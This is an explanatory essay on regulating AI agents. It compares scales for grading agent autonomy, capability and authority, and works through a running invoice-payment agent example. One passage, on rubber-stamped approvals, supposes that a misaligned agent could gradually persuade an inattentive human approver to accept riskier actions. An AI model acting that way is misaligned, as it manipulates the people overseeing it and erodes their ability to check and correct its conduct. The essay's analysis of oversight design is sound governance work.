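# Measuring the Capability and Autonomy of AI Agents as a Basis for Regulation

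## What an AI agent is and what a regulator needs to know about it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to arrange a business trip searches for flights, compares prices, fills in forms and pays, deciding what to do next as it goes. Most recent agents run on a large language model, the same technology that powers chatbots. Programmers were the first to adopt them, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the public programming interface of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each account for a few per cent at most.

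A regulator that wants to put heavier duties on some agents than on others has to measure how they differ. The harm an agent can do depends on what it is able to accomplish, how much it does before a human checks it, and what it can access, such as a single mailbox or a company's bank account. These factors vary between agents, and some change within months. A measure that stayed the same for years would make rules easier to write and follow, but whether one is feasible depends first on what an agent consists of.

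### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a payment. Engineers turn it into an agent by building software around it, called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model its instructions, passes its requests to other programs and returns the results. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four components: the model, the harness, the tools (services such as e-mail or accounting software) and the environment in which the agent runs, including the files and systems it can access. Permissions apply to the last three. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block".

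The parts work together in a loop. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a human. For example, a firm might use an agent to handle its invoices. When a supplier's invoice arrives by e-mail, the model requests the attachment, and the scaffold checks that the agent has permission, opens the file and passes its contents to the model. The model then requests the matching purchase order, which is for 40 chairs, while the invoice bills 44. So it requests the delivery note, which also shows 44, along with a message from the purchasing department that explains the extra four. It then enters the invoice in the ledger and prepares the payment. The model chose to look up the delivery note after it had seen the mismatch, a step that nobody had scripted.

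The firm can use this agent in two versions. Version 1 waits for an employee to approve every payment. Version 2 pays invoices under €500 without approval and waits for approval on the rest. Both run on the same model, with the same tools and the same access to the firm's account. They may differ by just a few lines in the scaffold, and a regulator who examined only the model would not find the difference.

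The scaffold also affects how well an agent performs. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report (Liu, 2026), cites an early demonstration in which placing GPT-3.5 in an iterative loop raised its accuracy on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, above the score of the stronger GPT-4 without a loop. One coding test of such an old model is thin evidence about current systems. The report also describes a newer benchmark, WildClawBench, which provides more direct evidence because results change when only the scaffold is swapped and the tasks and workspace stay the same. Liu concludes that testing the model alone is not enough to assess an agent in use, and that evaluators should test the model and scaffold together.

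That is awkward for a regulator, because the model and the scaffold often have different makers. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer who builds and runs the larger system, and the user who gives it a goal. In the invoice case, one company trained the model, another wrote the scaffold and connected it to the bank, and the firm chose the €500 figure. The firm is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Each of the three controls something the other two may be unable to see.

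### The dispute over the word

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be regarded as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, including a thermostat. The narrower 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes thermostats because it requires a system to take "actions which consistently contribute towards achieving goals" over an extended period, without its behaviour having been specified in advance. Anthropic currently defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use when accomplishing a task", rather than following a fixed script.

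Even a single company may need more than one definition of an agent. For its 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic counted any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, because the company can see which tools a customer's system calls but has little view of how the customer built it. This definition covers a program that sends every invoice through the same fixed steps, including payment, and uses a model only to read the amount. Anthropic's other definition excludes that program because it follows a script.

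OpenAI has more than one definition of an agent. Its developer tutorial, *Building agents*, defines an agent by its instructions, guardrails and tools, and excludes chatbots that only answer questions. The company's press material uses a looser definition, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which the programmer Willison (2025) added to a collection of such definitions in October 2025. Public bodies have not settled on a definition either. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", a term it uses mostly for several agents that work together. In its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, Singapore acknowledged that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" (quoted in Raji and Bashir (2026), *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). In September, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining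 AI Agents*, still found no standard definition.

The dispute over what "agent" means affects any rule that uses the word. If a statute regulated "agentic AI" in the OECD's sense, it would exclude both versions of the invoice agent, since each is a single agent. If it used Russell and Norvig's definition, it would cover heating controls. According to *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, vendors can exploit this ambiguity by calling simple automation an "agent" to sell it for more, or by calling a powerful tool-using system an "assistant" to avoid scrutiny. This is an argument from incentives, but the company definitions that CSIS compares differ enough to make both tactics possible. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey's description appears to include them as a rudimentary form of agent.

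A narrow definition has a drawback too. In *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of eleven official and private frameworks, Osmond and Jego (2026) warn that if regulators reserve the term for the most advanced systems, they create a safe harbour for systems just below that threshold. A single model that plans and carries out multi-step actions would be exempt, although it already has the loop and the tools that create the risk.

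Some experts would therefore abandon the single definition. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report on a workshop of more than 40 specialists and recommend describing systems along dimensions such as autonomy, learning capacity and goal-directedness, which they expect to hold up better over time. Shavit and colleagues had already written that no clear line separates agents from other AI systems, and proposed degrees of "agenticness" instead. This is good advice for researchers but helps legislators less, because a legal duty either applies or does not, and someone still has to choose where on each dimension it begins.

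### Capability, autonomy and authority

For the invoice agent, three properties matter most, and the firm can change each while the other two stay as they are.

Capability is what an agent can accomplish when someone sets it up well and lets it try. Suppose the vendor replaces the model in version 1 with a stronger one that recognises forged invoices the old one missed. The agent's capability has risen, but an employee still approves every payment and the agent still has access to the same account.

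Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without human direction or approval. Moving from version 1 to version 2 raises autonomy without changing the model, the tools or the account.

An agent's authority covers the actions it is permitted to take and the resources it is permitted to use. If the firm also lets version 1 pay wages from the payroll account, and an employee still approves each payment, the agent's authority has grown, but its capability and level of supervision have not changed.

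Sources use these terms differently. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats the power to make transactions within predefined limits as a matter of authority, so version 2's €500 would count as authority. Two questions help to distinguish the properties: which payments can the agent make at all, and does a person have to agree first? The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) likewise treats autonomy and authority as settings that an organisation can adjust, with human approval for high-consequence tasks and divided access to critical systems.

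*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for separating autonomy from capability. It describes how a developer could run the same agent at five levels of autonomy, which differ in the role left to the user, while keeping the model, tools, environment and request fixed. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day, while an agent with many powerful tools may stop to ask the user at every step. Authority is also distinct from capability. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a machine that can administer medication but does not thereby have permission to do so in a hospital.

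Osmond and Jego reject part of this picture. They argue that autonomy is not a matter of degree: a system either produces one output and stops, or runs in a loop with tools, and the difference is structural. On this view, a huge model that only generates text has no agency, while a small old model with a loop and write access to a database has a great deal. They are right that model size is a poor guide. But both versions of the invoice agent run in a loop with the same tools, and only one spends money before anyone checks. A test based only on whether the loop exists would classify them the same way. Osmond and Jego could answer that the remaining difference lies in permissions and code, which they want regulators to examine, in which case the disagreement is largely about vocabulary.

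In practice, the properties affect one another. A firm whose agent misreads one invoice in ten will keep version 1, but if the error rate falls to one in ten thousand, version 2 starts to look sensible. Shavit and colleagues note that better performance can "unlock" a system's use as an agent. Autonomy can also rise while the product stays much the same. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, a programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the figures do not isolate the effect of experience. They still give a regulator reason to doubt that an agent's autonomy will be the same a year after its release.

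### What depends on the classification

The most direct effect is on testing. CSIS proposes that US defence agencies require vendors to place each system in agreed categories. A high-autonomy agent that interacts with critical systems would then face scenario tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make it fail, while a low-autonomy advisory tool could need less testing. *ARC* proposes that operators seeking a higher autonomy level provide evidence of more supervised hours, with fewer interventions during them. Under rules of this kind, the supplier of version 2 would have more to prove than the supplier of version 1, even though both versions would get the same score on a test of their shared model.

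The duty to supervise also changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without grades of autonomy, regulators risk applying identical standards to very different agents, overburdening harmless ones and leaving dangerous ones under-regulated. For version 1, a rule could require that the employee who approves payments has the time and information to refuse them, because users, as Anthropic acknowledges, sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. If the employee approves 300 invoices in a morning without checking them, version 1 works much like version 2, even though the software has not changed. For version 2, nobody sees the small payments beforehand, so supervisors have to rely on logs, samples and the power to stop the agent.

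Suppose version 2 pays a forged invoice for €480 without any employee's approval. Whether the law counts the software as an agent may also determine whether the firm has to report the loss as an AI incident, or keep records that would let an investigator reconstruct it. Someone has to answer for the money either way. Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that such a system causes.

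A prohibition depends more than any other kind of rule on how its category is defined. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes full autonomy as the condition in which people cede all human control. A ban in those terms would not cover Version 2, since the firm sets the limit and can withdraw it. Arguably, it would not cover an agent with a limit of €5 million either. To ban that agent but allow Version 2, a legislator would need a finer measure than the presence or absence of human control.

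### Three meanings of "fixed baseline"

A "fixed baseline" can mean a definition, a scale or a threshold that regulators set once and keep for years.

A fixed definition settles which systems the law covers, but it can become outdated. Tabassi and colleagues warn that a definition based on the current state of the art may tie regulators to concepts that don't fit later systems.

A fixed scale ranks the covered systems, for example by how much a human has to approve or by how long a task the agent can complete. Agents can move up the scale without changing what its grades mean, so progress is less likely to make it outdated. But it can still stop fitting the way people work. Claude Code has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can intervene later, and it can hand parts of a job to other agents that run in parallel. A scale that counted approvals per action would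 be sensible enough for the first version of an agent but hard to apply to one that works this way.

A fixed threshold is the point on a scale at which a duty begins. Suppose a law required human approval for every payment above €500 made by an agent. If that figure stayed the same for decades, inflation would push more and more ordinary invoices above it. An agent could also make thousands of €499 payments without needing approval. A capability threshold becomes outdated for a different reason. As models improve, more of them cross it, until it no longer separates exceptional systems from ordinary ones.

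A legislature can fix the definition, the scale or the threshold and let the other two change. For example, it might write the definition into a statute, leave the scale to a standards body and have an agency revise the threshold every year. An argument that one of them can last therefore doesn't show that the other two can. Whether any of them can last depends on how well anyone can measure agents and how fast the agents change.

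## Scales that grade autonomy by the human's role

Regulators looking for a scale that could last can borrow from several that grade a machine by the part of the job it leaves to a person. The oldest comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people operate remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms when a computer takes over some of the control. The scale's ten levels run from a human who makes every decision to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, the computer acts and then reports what it did, and at level 8 it reports only if asked.

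Version 1 of the invoice agent, in which an employee approves every payment, is at level 5. For payments under €500, version 2 is at level 7 if it notifies an employee afterwards, and at level 8 if the employee has to check a log to find out about them.

Sheridan later revised the idea with two colleagues in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). They wanted to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far, since automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They gave a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. In both versions of the invoice agent, software collects the documents, compares them and sends the money, so the versions differ only in who chooses to pay. A regulator who used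 this model would know which functions rely on human judgement, but would have to give each system four grades instead of one.

### The levels of driving automation

The best-known scale of this kind grades cars. It dates from January 2014, and the current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its levels divide up the "dynamic driving task". An explainer by the US standards body ANSI (2018, since updated) quotes a definition of this task that includes every "operational and tactical" function a driver performs in real time in traffic. That covers steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing the destination. Each system also has an "operational design domain", the conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular areas, roads or speeds.

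At Level 0 the driver does all of the driving. A Level 1 system takes over steering or speed for a sustained period, and a Level 2 system takes over both. At both levels the driver supervises throughout and steps in when necessary. Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car's level, because it acts only for a moment. From Level 3 up, the system does all of the driving within its stated conditions, so the person no longer has to watch the road.

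When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, it asks a person to take over, and that person has to be ready to drive. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's summary of the standard, the system disengages an appropriate time after the request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person on standby because it can bring the car to a safe state itself. A Level 5 system is also not restricted to stated conditions and can drive wherever a human could.

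None of these boundaries measures how well the car drives. A slow shuttle that runs without a driver on one fenced route in dry weather can be at Level 4, while a car that crosses a continent without an error is still at Level 2 if its makers designed it for a driver who supervises continually. SAE assigns roles according to the design, whatever each party actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still counts as the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, and one vehicle may offer several features. SAE also states that the document is not a safety standard. A regulator can infer from a high level who should be in charge, but not how often the car will crash.

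### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability, draws on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to propose a similar taxonomy for AI agents. Feng and colleagues worked out their five levels in more detail and named each after the role left to the user. They chose their example systems in June 2025, and many such products have gained new modes since.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps | Examples |
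|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it | Makes the plan; invokes or approves every action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for preferences and expertise | Gives feedback and requests changes | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
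| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it fails or reaches a high-risk step | Approves consequential actions; can say beforehand which ones need approval | Devin, Manus |
| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The paper illustrates all five levels with one request, in which a user wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At L1 the user runs the searches, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, with the agent reading reports and the user analysing the data. At L3 the agent does most of the reading and analysis. It asks the user which literature to explore further, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over directly. At L4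 the agent shows its plan only for information and interrupts the user for little more than a password or a final confirmation. At L5 the agent delivers the finished report, finding another route if it meets an obstacle.

L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user at both levels. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent decides on a casual document in bullet points and asks only for approval, so the user can still reject the plan but no longer helps shape it.

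At L5, the user also loses the veto. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of this level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it can be useful when the material is so complex that a user would introduce errors, or when the agent works in a closed environment and its actions have no consequences outside it.

Only the user's role changes from one level to the next, which supports their claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The claim is stronger for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can always make a capable agent ask the user more often, but removing every check from a weak agent produces an autonomous agent that fails at its job. A regulator could therefore order a lower level of autonomy, much as it can order a speed limiter, without waiting for anyone to measure the model's capability.

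Not every scale separates autonomy from capability. Morris and colleagues, who proposed levels of artificial general intelligence in 2023, expect higher levels of autonomy to come with progress in capability. Lassiter and Bent set this scale beside the one from Feng and colleagues, and the labels conflict. For Morris and colleagues, a "consultant" is an AI that helps when a human calls on it, at level 2. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, who advises an agent that runs the project, at level 3. A contract for a "consultant-level" agent could therefore describe two quite different products.

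### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels for regulation through autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body would issue them. This could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a private company.

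The vendor of version 1 would apply by giving the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent behaves at L4 and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a better case. The certificate would stay with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents could read it. Testers could also use it to choose which components to examine. At L4 and L5 they might concentrate on the components that make long-term plans, and at L2 and L3 on the ones that decide when to consult the user.

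If the vendor gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would become invalid and the vendor would have to repeat the procedure. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster route for minor updates. Vendors that replace the underlying model every few months would need it, and someone would have to decide which updates count as minor.

The certifier also needs a way to determine an agent's level. Reading the code helps but misses much of how the agent and its user interact, so Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that passes is L5. Otherwise, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

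This test would grade Version 1 correctly, because it stops at the first payment and cannot finish unattended. In other cases the procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose a vendor designs an agent for L4, but the model is so weak that the agent passes only when the user does part of the work. The test would put it at L2. If the vendor then swapped in a stronger model and changed nothing else, the grade would rise to L4. A certifier could partly avoid this problem by checking separately whether the scaffold forces the agent to stop and ask.

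### What an organisation is willing to answer for

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from the oil company ExxonMobil that is meant for companies deciding whether to use an agent. This "Allowed Autonomy Level" concerns "the level of accountability that an organization is willing to assume", whereas a certificate records what an outsider has verified. At A1, "hands on", a human calls the agent for one small task at a time. At A2, "instructions on", the agent recommends and the human acts. At A3, "eyes on", the agent carries out a workflow under supervision, and each action must be approved, reversible or covered by safeguards against its effects. At A4, "mind on", humans set the goal and the limits but do not approve single steps, even irreversible ones. At A5, "mind off", humans set policy and leave the decisions to the agent.

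Reviewers set the autonomy level in two steps. They first grade what the agent can do, from C1 for a simple model or tool to C5 for a system that could run a whole operation. This grade limits the autonomy level, so a C3 agent can get A3 at most. Reviewers then consider what could go wrong, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable, and lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

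Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs one level below their ceiling. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 because it could plan and complete the repairs alone, but the company runs it at A3 because a badly supervised repair can corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment in a well. These cases show how reviewers reach a grade, but they are weak evidence that the grades reduce harm because they include no figures on errors or accidents avoided.

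The Allowed Autonomy Level and the certificate both set a maximum, but the people who set them are accountable to different parties. ExxonMobil's reviewers finish their review when the company is prepared to accept the risk. That rule is sensible where the company bears most of the losses, as with its own data, but it protects others less well. A firm willing to take large risks could grant its agent A5 and leave customers or suppliers to bear the losses from its mistakes, so a regulator that adopted the scale would have to decide for itself which risks are acceptable.

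### The invoice agent on each scale

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's permission to take part in an action from the independence with which it may proceed. At A0 the agent only observes, and at A1 it recommends. At A2 it acts after human approval or an equivalent external confirmation, at A3 it acts alone within bounded authority, and at A4 it can also delegate authority to subordinates. The agent is unsupervised at this scale's A3, unlike at ExxonMobil's.

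| Scale | Version 1 | Version 2, payments under €500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 7 or 8 |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A3 or A4 |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A2 | A3 |

Both versions are L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because an L4 user may specify in advance which actions need approval, as the €500 limit does. L4 covers a very wide range of agents, from one that stops at every payment to one that works for a week and stops once, provided that the user can take part in some way. An agent reaches L5 only if it offers its user nothing beyond logs and an off-switch.

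A small change in the wording of the definitions would put version 2 at a different level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same five levels for public authorities but describes the human at L5 as someone who monitors and can intervene. Under that definition, version 2 is at L5 whenever it pays a small invoice. A statute that referred to "level 5 agents" would therefore have to include the definition of level 5.

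On ExxonMobil's scale, the grade of version 2 depends on what happens after a mistake. If the €500 cap and a reliable way of recovering money from suppliers count as sufficient safeguards, a reviewer could justify A3. If a payment is practically impossible to recover once the bank has sent it, A4 fits better. Two careful reviewers could grade the same agent differently because they disagree about the firm's suppliers and its bank.

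SAE's levels apply only to vehicles, but they offer a useful analogy. Version 1 resembles Level 2 because a human supervises it throughout. Version 2 resembles Level 3 because it works alone under stated conditions, here on invoices below €500, and calls for a person when an invoice falls outside them.

### Hard cases

A level based on design, like those of SAE and of Feng and colleagues, stays the same even if the employee who supervises version 1 approves every payment without looking. That is useful after a loss, because the firm assigned someone to check and can't escape responsibility by showing that the person didn't. But the level is wrong as a forecast of harm. Feng and colleagues treat "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at L4, and add that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier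 actions.

They also give an example in which the grade measures danger poorly even when the approver is paying attention. Some company safety policies treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. An L5 agent that does so would meet that criterion, while an L4 agent that needs one click of approval would not, although the risks are similar. A regulator can still use the design grade to assign duties, but it needs separate data on what approvers actually do.

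Agents that direct other agents raise a different problem. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to look up a supplier's bank details, the invoice agent becomes the second agent's user. The second agent could then be at L1, the lowest level of autonomy, with no person involved. Approvers can be software too. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists "agent-approving agents" among the developments at the frontier of software engineering. If the firm replaced its employee with such an agent, version 1 would remain at L4, even though no person would see any payment before it went out. A law that used the scale to ensure human oversight would have to specify that the approver must be a person.

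A group of agents also needs a grade as a whole. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a system of several agents the highest risk tier of any member. ExxonMobil's data-repair system suggests that this can be too low. Each of its specialised agents is C3, but a supervising agent breaks the goal of finding and fixing gaps into steps and passes them on, and Zheng and colleagues grade the combination C4. Those grades measure capability rather than risk, but the same reasoning applies to risk because a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. Combining agents can also raise autonomy, even if each agent keeps its old settings, because, as Safin and Balta point out, delegation often replaces a person who used to handle part of the job.

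An agent's level can also change within a single task. Version 2 pays a €480 invoice alone and a minute later stops for approval on one of €3,000. Safin and Balta distinguish two kinds of stop. A checkpoint is a fixed pause at a predetermined step, whatever the agent has produced so far. In escalation, the agent itself decides to stop, for example because the documents contradict each other or its confidence in an answer is low. An inspector can find a checkpoint in the workflow and test it. Escalation works only as well as the agent judges its own limits, so here the degree of human control depends on the agent's capability.

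SAE's solution for cars, grading the feature in use, would work here too. Osmani likewise advises engineers to choose a level for each task and to ask what verification makes that level defensible. For the invoice agent, a regulator could record separate grades for reading documents, making small payments and making large ones, then attach duties only to the payments. An autonomy certificate is simpler because it states a single maximum, but it could give the same grade to an agent that pays unsupervised and one that reads unsupervised but asks before every payment.

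### Objections to a single number

The most common objection to these scales is that they reduce several variables to one number. Safin and Balta argue this by adding a second scale for agency, by which they mean what an agent's tools and information allow it to perceive and affect. It runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to making changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings has high autonomy but can't alter any official record, whereas an equally autonomous agent that files procurement contracts can do a great deal of damage. They conclude that designers can't treat the two scales as independent, because the less often a human can correct errors, the less an agent should be able to affect. They illustrate this with curves that they describe as a sketch, not a formal relationship.

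Feng and colleagues can accept most of this. They already distinguish agency from autonomy, and they claim that a developer can set each one separately. This is compatible with Safin and Balta's claim that a developer would be unwise to choose one without considering the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy as one property among several.

But more variables don't always produce a finer classification. Liu and colleagues score an agent on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, access to data and control over other agents, and use Feng and colleagues' level as a further input. They put an agent in the highest tier if any one dimension scores "high", so that an average can't hide a serious danger. Full authority to execute transactions scores high, which alone would probably put both versions of the invoice agent in the top tier, despite the approval step that distinguishes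 them. The rule is cautious, but it gives the firm no reason to prefer version 1.

Zheng and colleagues defend short scales on practical grounds. In a large company, lawyers and risk managers assess agents alongside engineers, and they may ignore a scale they find too complicated or apply it inconsistently. This is a good argument for using few grades, but it does not show that the grades should all measure the same thing. Zheng and colleagues also avoid tying their levels to particular models or benchmarks, since those go out of date.

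Jamieson and Skraaning, who work in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, raise a more basic doubt. They agree with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that the existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves "a frustrating discrepancy between the models' predictions and real-life observations". This counts against using a level to predict how alert an approver will be. It counts less against using levels to allocate responsibility, because a law can require a person to check a payment without anyone having to predict how well that person will do it.

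Another problem with the comparison to cars is that driving is a bounded task, so SAE can list what it includes, but no such list exists for general agents. One scale in Lassiter and Bent's collection nevertheless runs from systems that perform a single automated task to systems that perform all tasks without oversight. It mixes the range of an agent's work with the degree of supervision, so an agent that does one narrow job unsupervised has no clear place on it.

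Feng and colleagues' roles avoid this problem because a user can be an approver for any kind of work. Their certificates also apply to one configuration in one environment, which gives regulators something like a car's operational design domain. For the invoice agent, it might be "supplier invoices, one bank account, payments under €500". A general assistant with a web browser and a company credit card has no comparable boundary unless someone imposes one, and without it regulators can learn little from the assistant's level about what it might do unsupervised.

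Many agents can wait for a person's decision, and in this respect they are easier to grade and control than cars. An invoice, for example, can be left until the next morning. The handover at Level 3 is so demanding because a car at motorway speed can't wait while a person considers a request. It is therefore realistic to require approval before each serious action for many agents, but not for one that defends a computer network during an attack, where the delay could do more harm than the mistake that approval was meant to prevent.

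## Profiles that describe an agent on several dimensions

An autonomy level shows a regulator who makes the decisions, but not how much harm a bad decision could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore grade agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which together form an "agentic profile". Efficacy is the power to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how intricate an aim the agent can pursue, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle.

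The framework first appeared as a preprint in April 2025. *Nature* published a version titled *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* on 12 August 2026. Its abstract, which The Living Library quotes, lists the same four dimensions. The preprint defines three of them with ordinary scales and the fourth, efficacy, with a matrix.

| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
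|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Cannot perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
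| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Works across most domains of human cognitive work |
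| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Does every kind of human cognitive task |

The autonomy scale adapts SAE's levels of driving automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the top grade, A.5, undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its objectives are robustly aligned with those of its principal.

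Goal complexity is hard to measure, although it is easy to recognise that setting a country's interest rate is more complex than turning off a light. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more actions that have to happen in parallel. Trade-offs also add complexity, as when a drone has to search a wide area while saving energy and avoiding hazards.

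They suggest several ways to quantify this, including the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and the length of the tasks an agent can complete. They also draw on the theory of computation, which sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. They match GC.1 to the class P, problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly even as they get larger. They match both GC.3 and GC.4 to NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find, so an assessor could not use this measure to choose between those two grades.

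### How the efficacy matrix works

An agent's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish four degrees of causal impact: observation only; constrained impact, where the agent has few actions or its effects are local and temporary; intermediate impact, which is substantial and lasting; and comprehensive impact, which approaches full control of the environment.

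There are three types of environment. A simulated environment has firm boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects directly, and its effects may be irreversible.

| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
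| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| None (the agent only observes) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Each grade in the matrix is the row number plus the column number minus 1, with the constrained, intermediate and comprehensive rows numbered 1, 2 and 3 and the columns numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. A constrained agent in a physical environment gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and an intermediate agent in a mediated environment gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

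Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain the tie by saying that an environment can amplify even limited capabilities. A delivery robot that can do little except roll along a pavement can still break someone's leg. A planning system that advises a hospital can change far more, but the hospital's staff have a chance to reject bad advice.

It is reasonable to give both agents attention, but the matrix also treats one step in environment as equal to one step in impact. It gives E.3 to an agent that fully controls a simulation, even though that agent may be unable to hurt anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer no data to support weighting environment and impact equally. They call the grades heuristics for use before an agent acts, and accept that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

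They point to "empowerment" as a more exact measure of impact. It estimates how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. On a scale from 0 to 1, they put the boundary between constrained and intermediate impact at 0.33 and between intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.67. But empowerment measures how much control an agent has, not how much the results matter. An agent that can choose among a hundred wallpaper colours might score higher than one with a single button that shuts down a power station.

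### Four historical profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the framework with four systems: AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016; ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of late 2022; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which they profile with tools; and Waymo's driverless car as it stood in early 2025. The first three are now historical, and none of the four profiles shows what current agents can do.

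| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |

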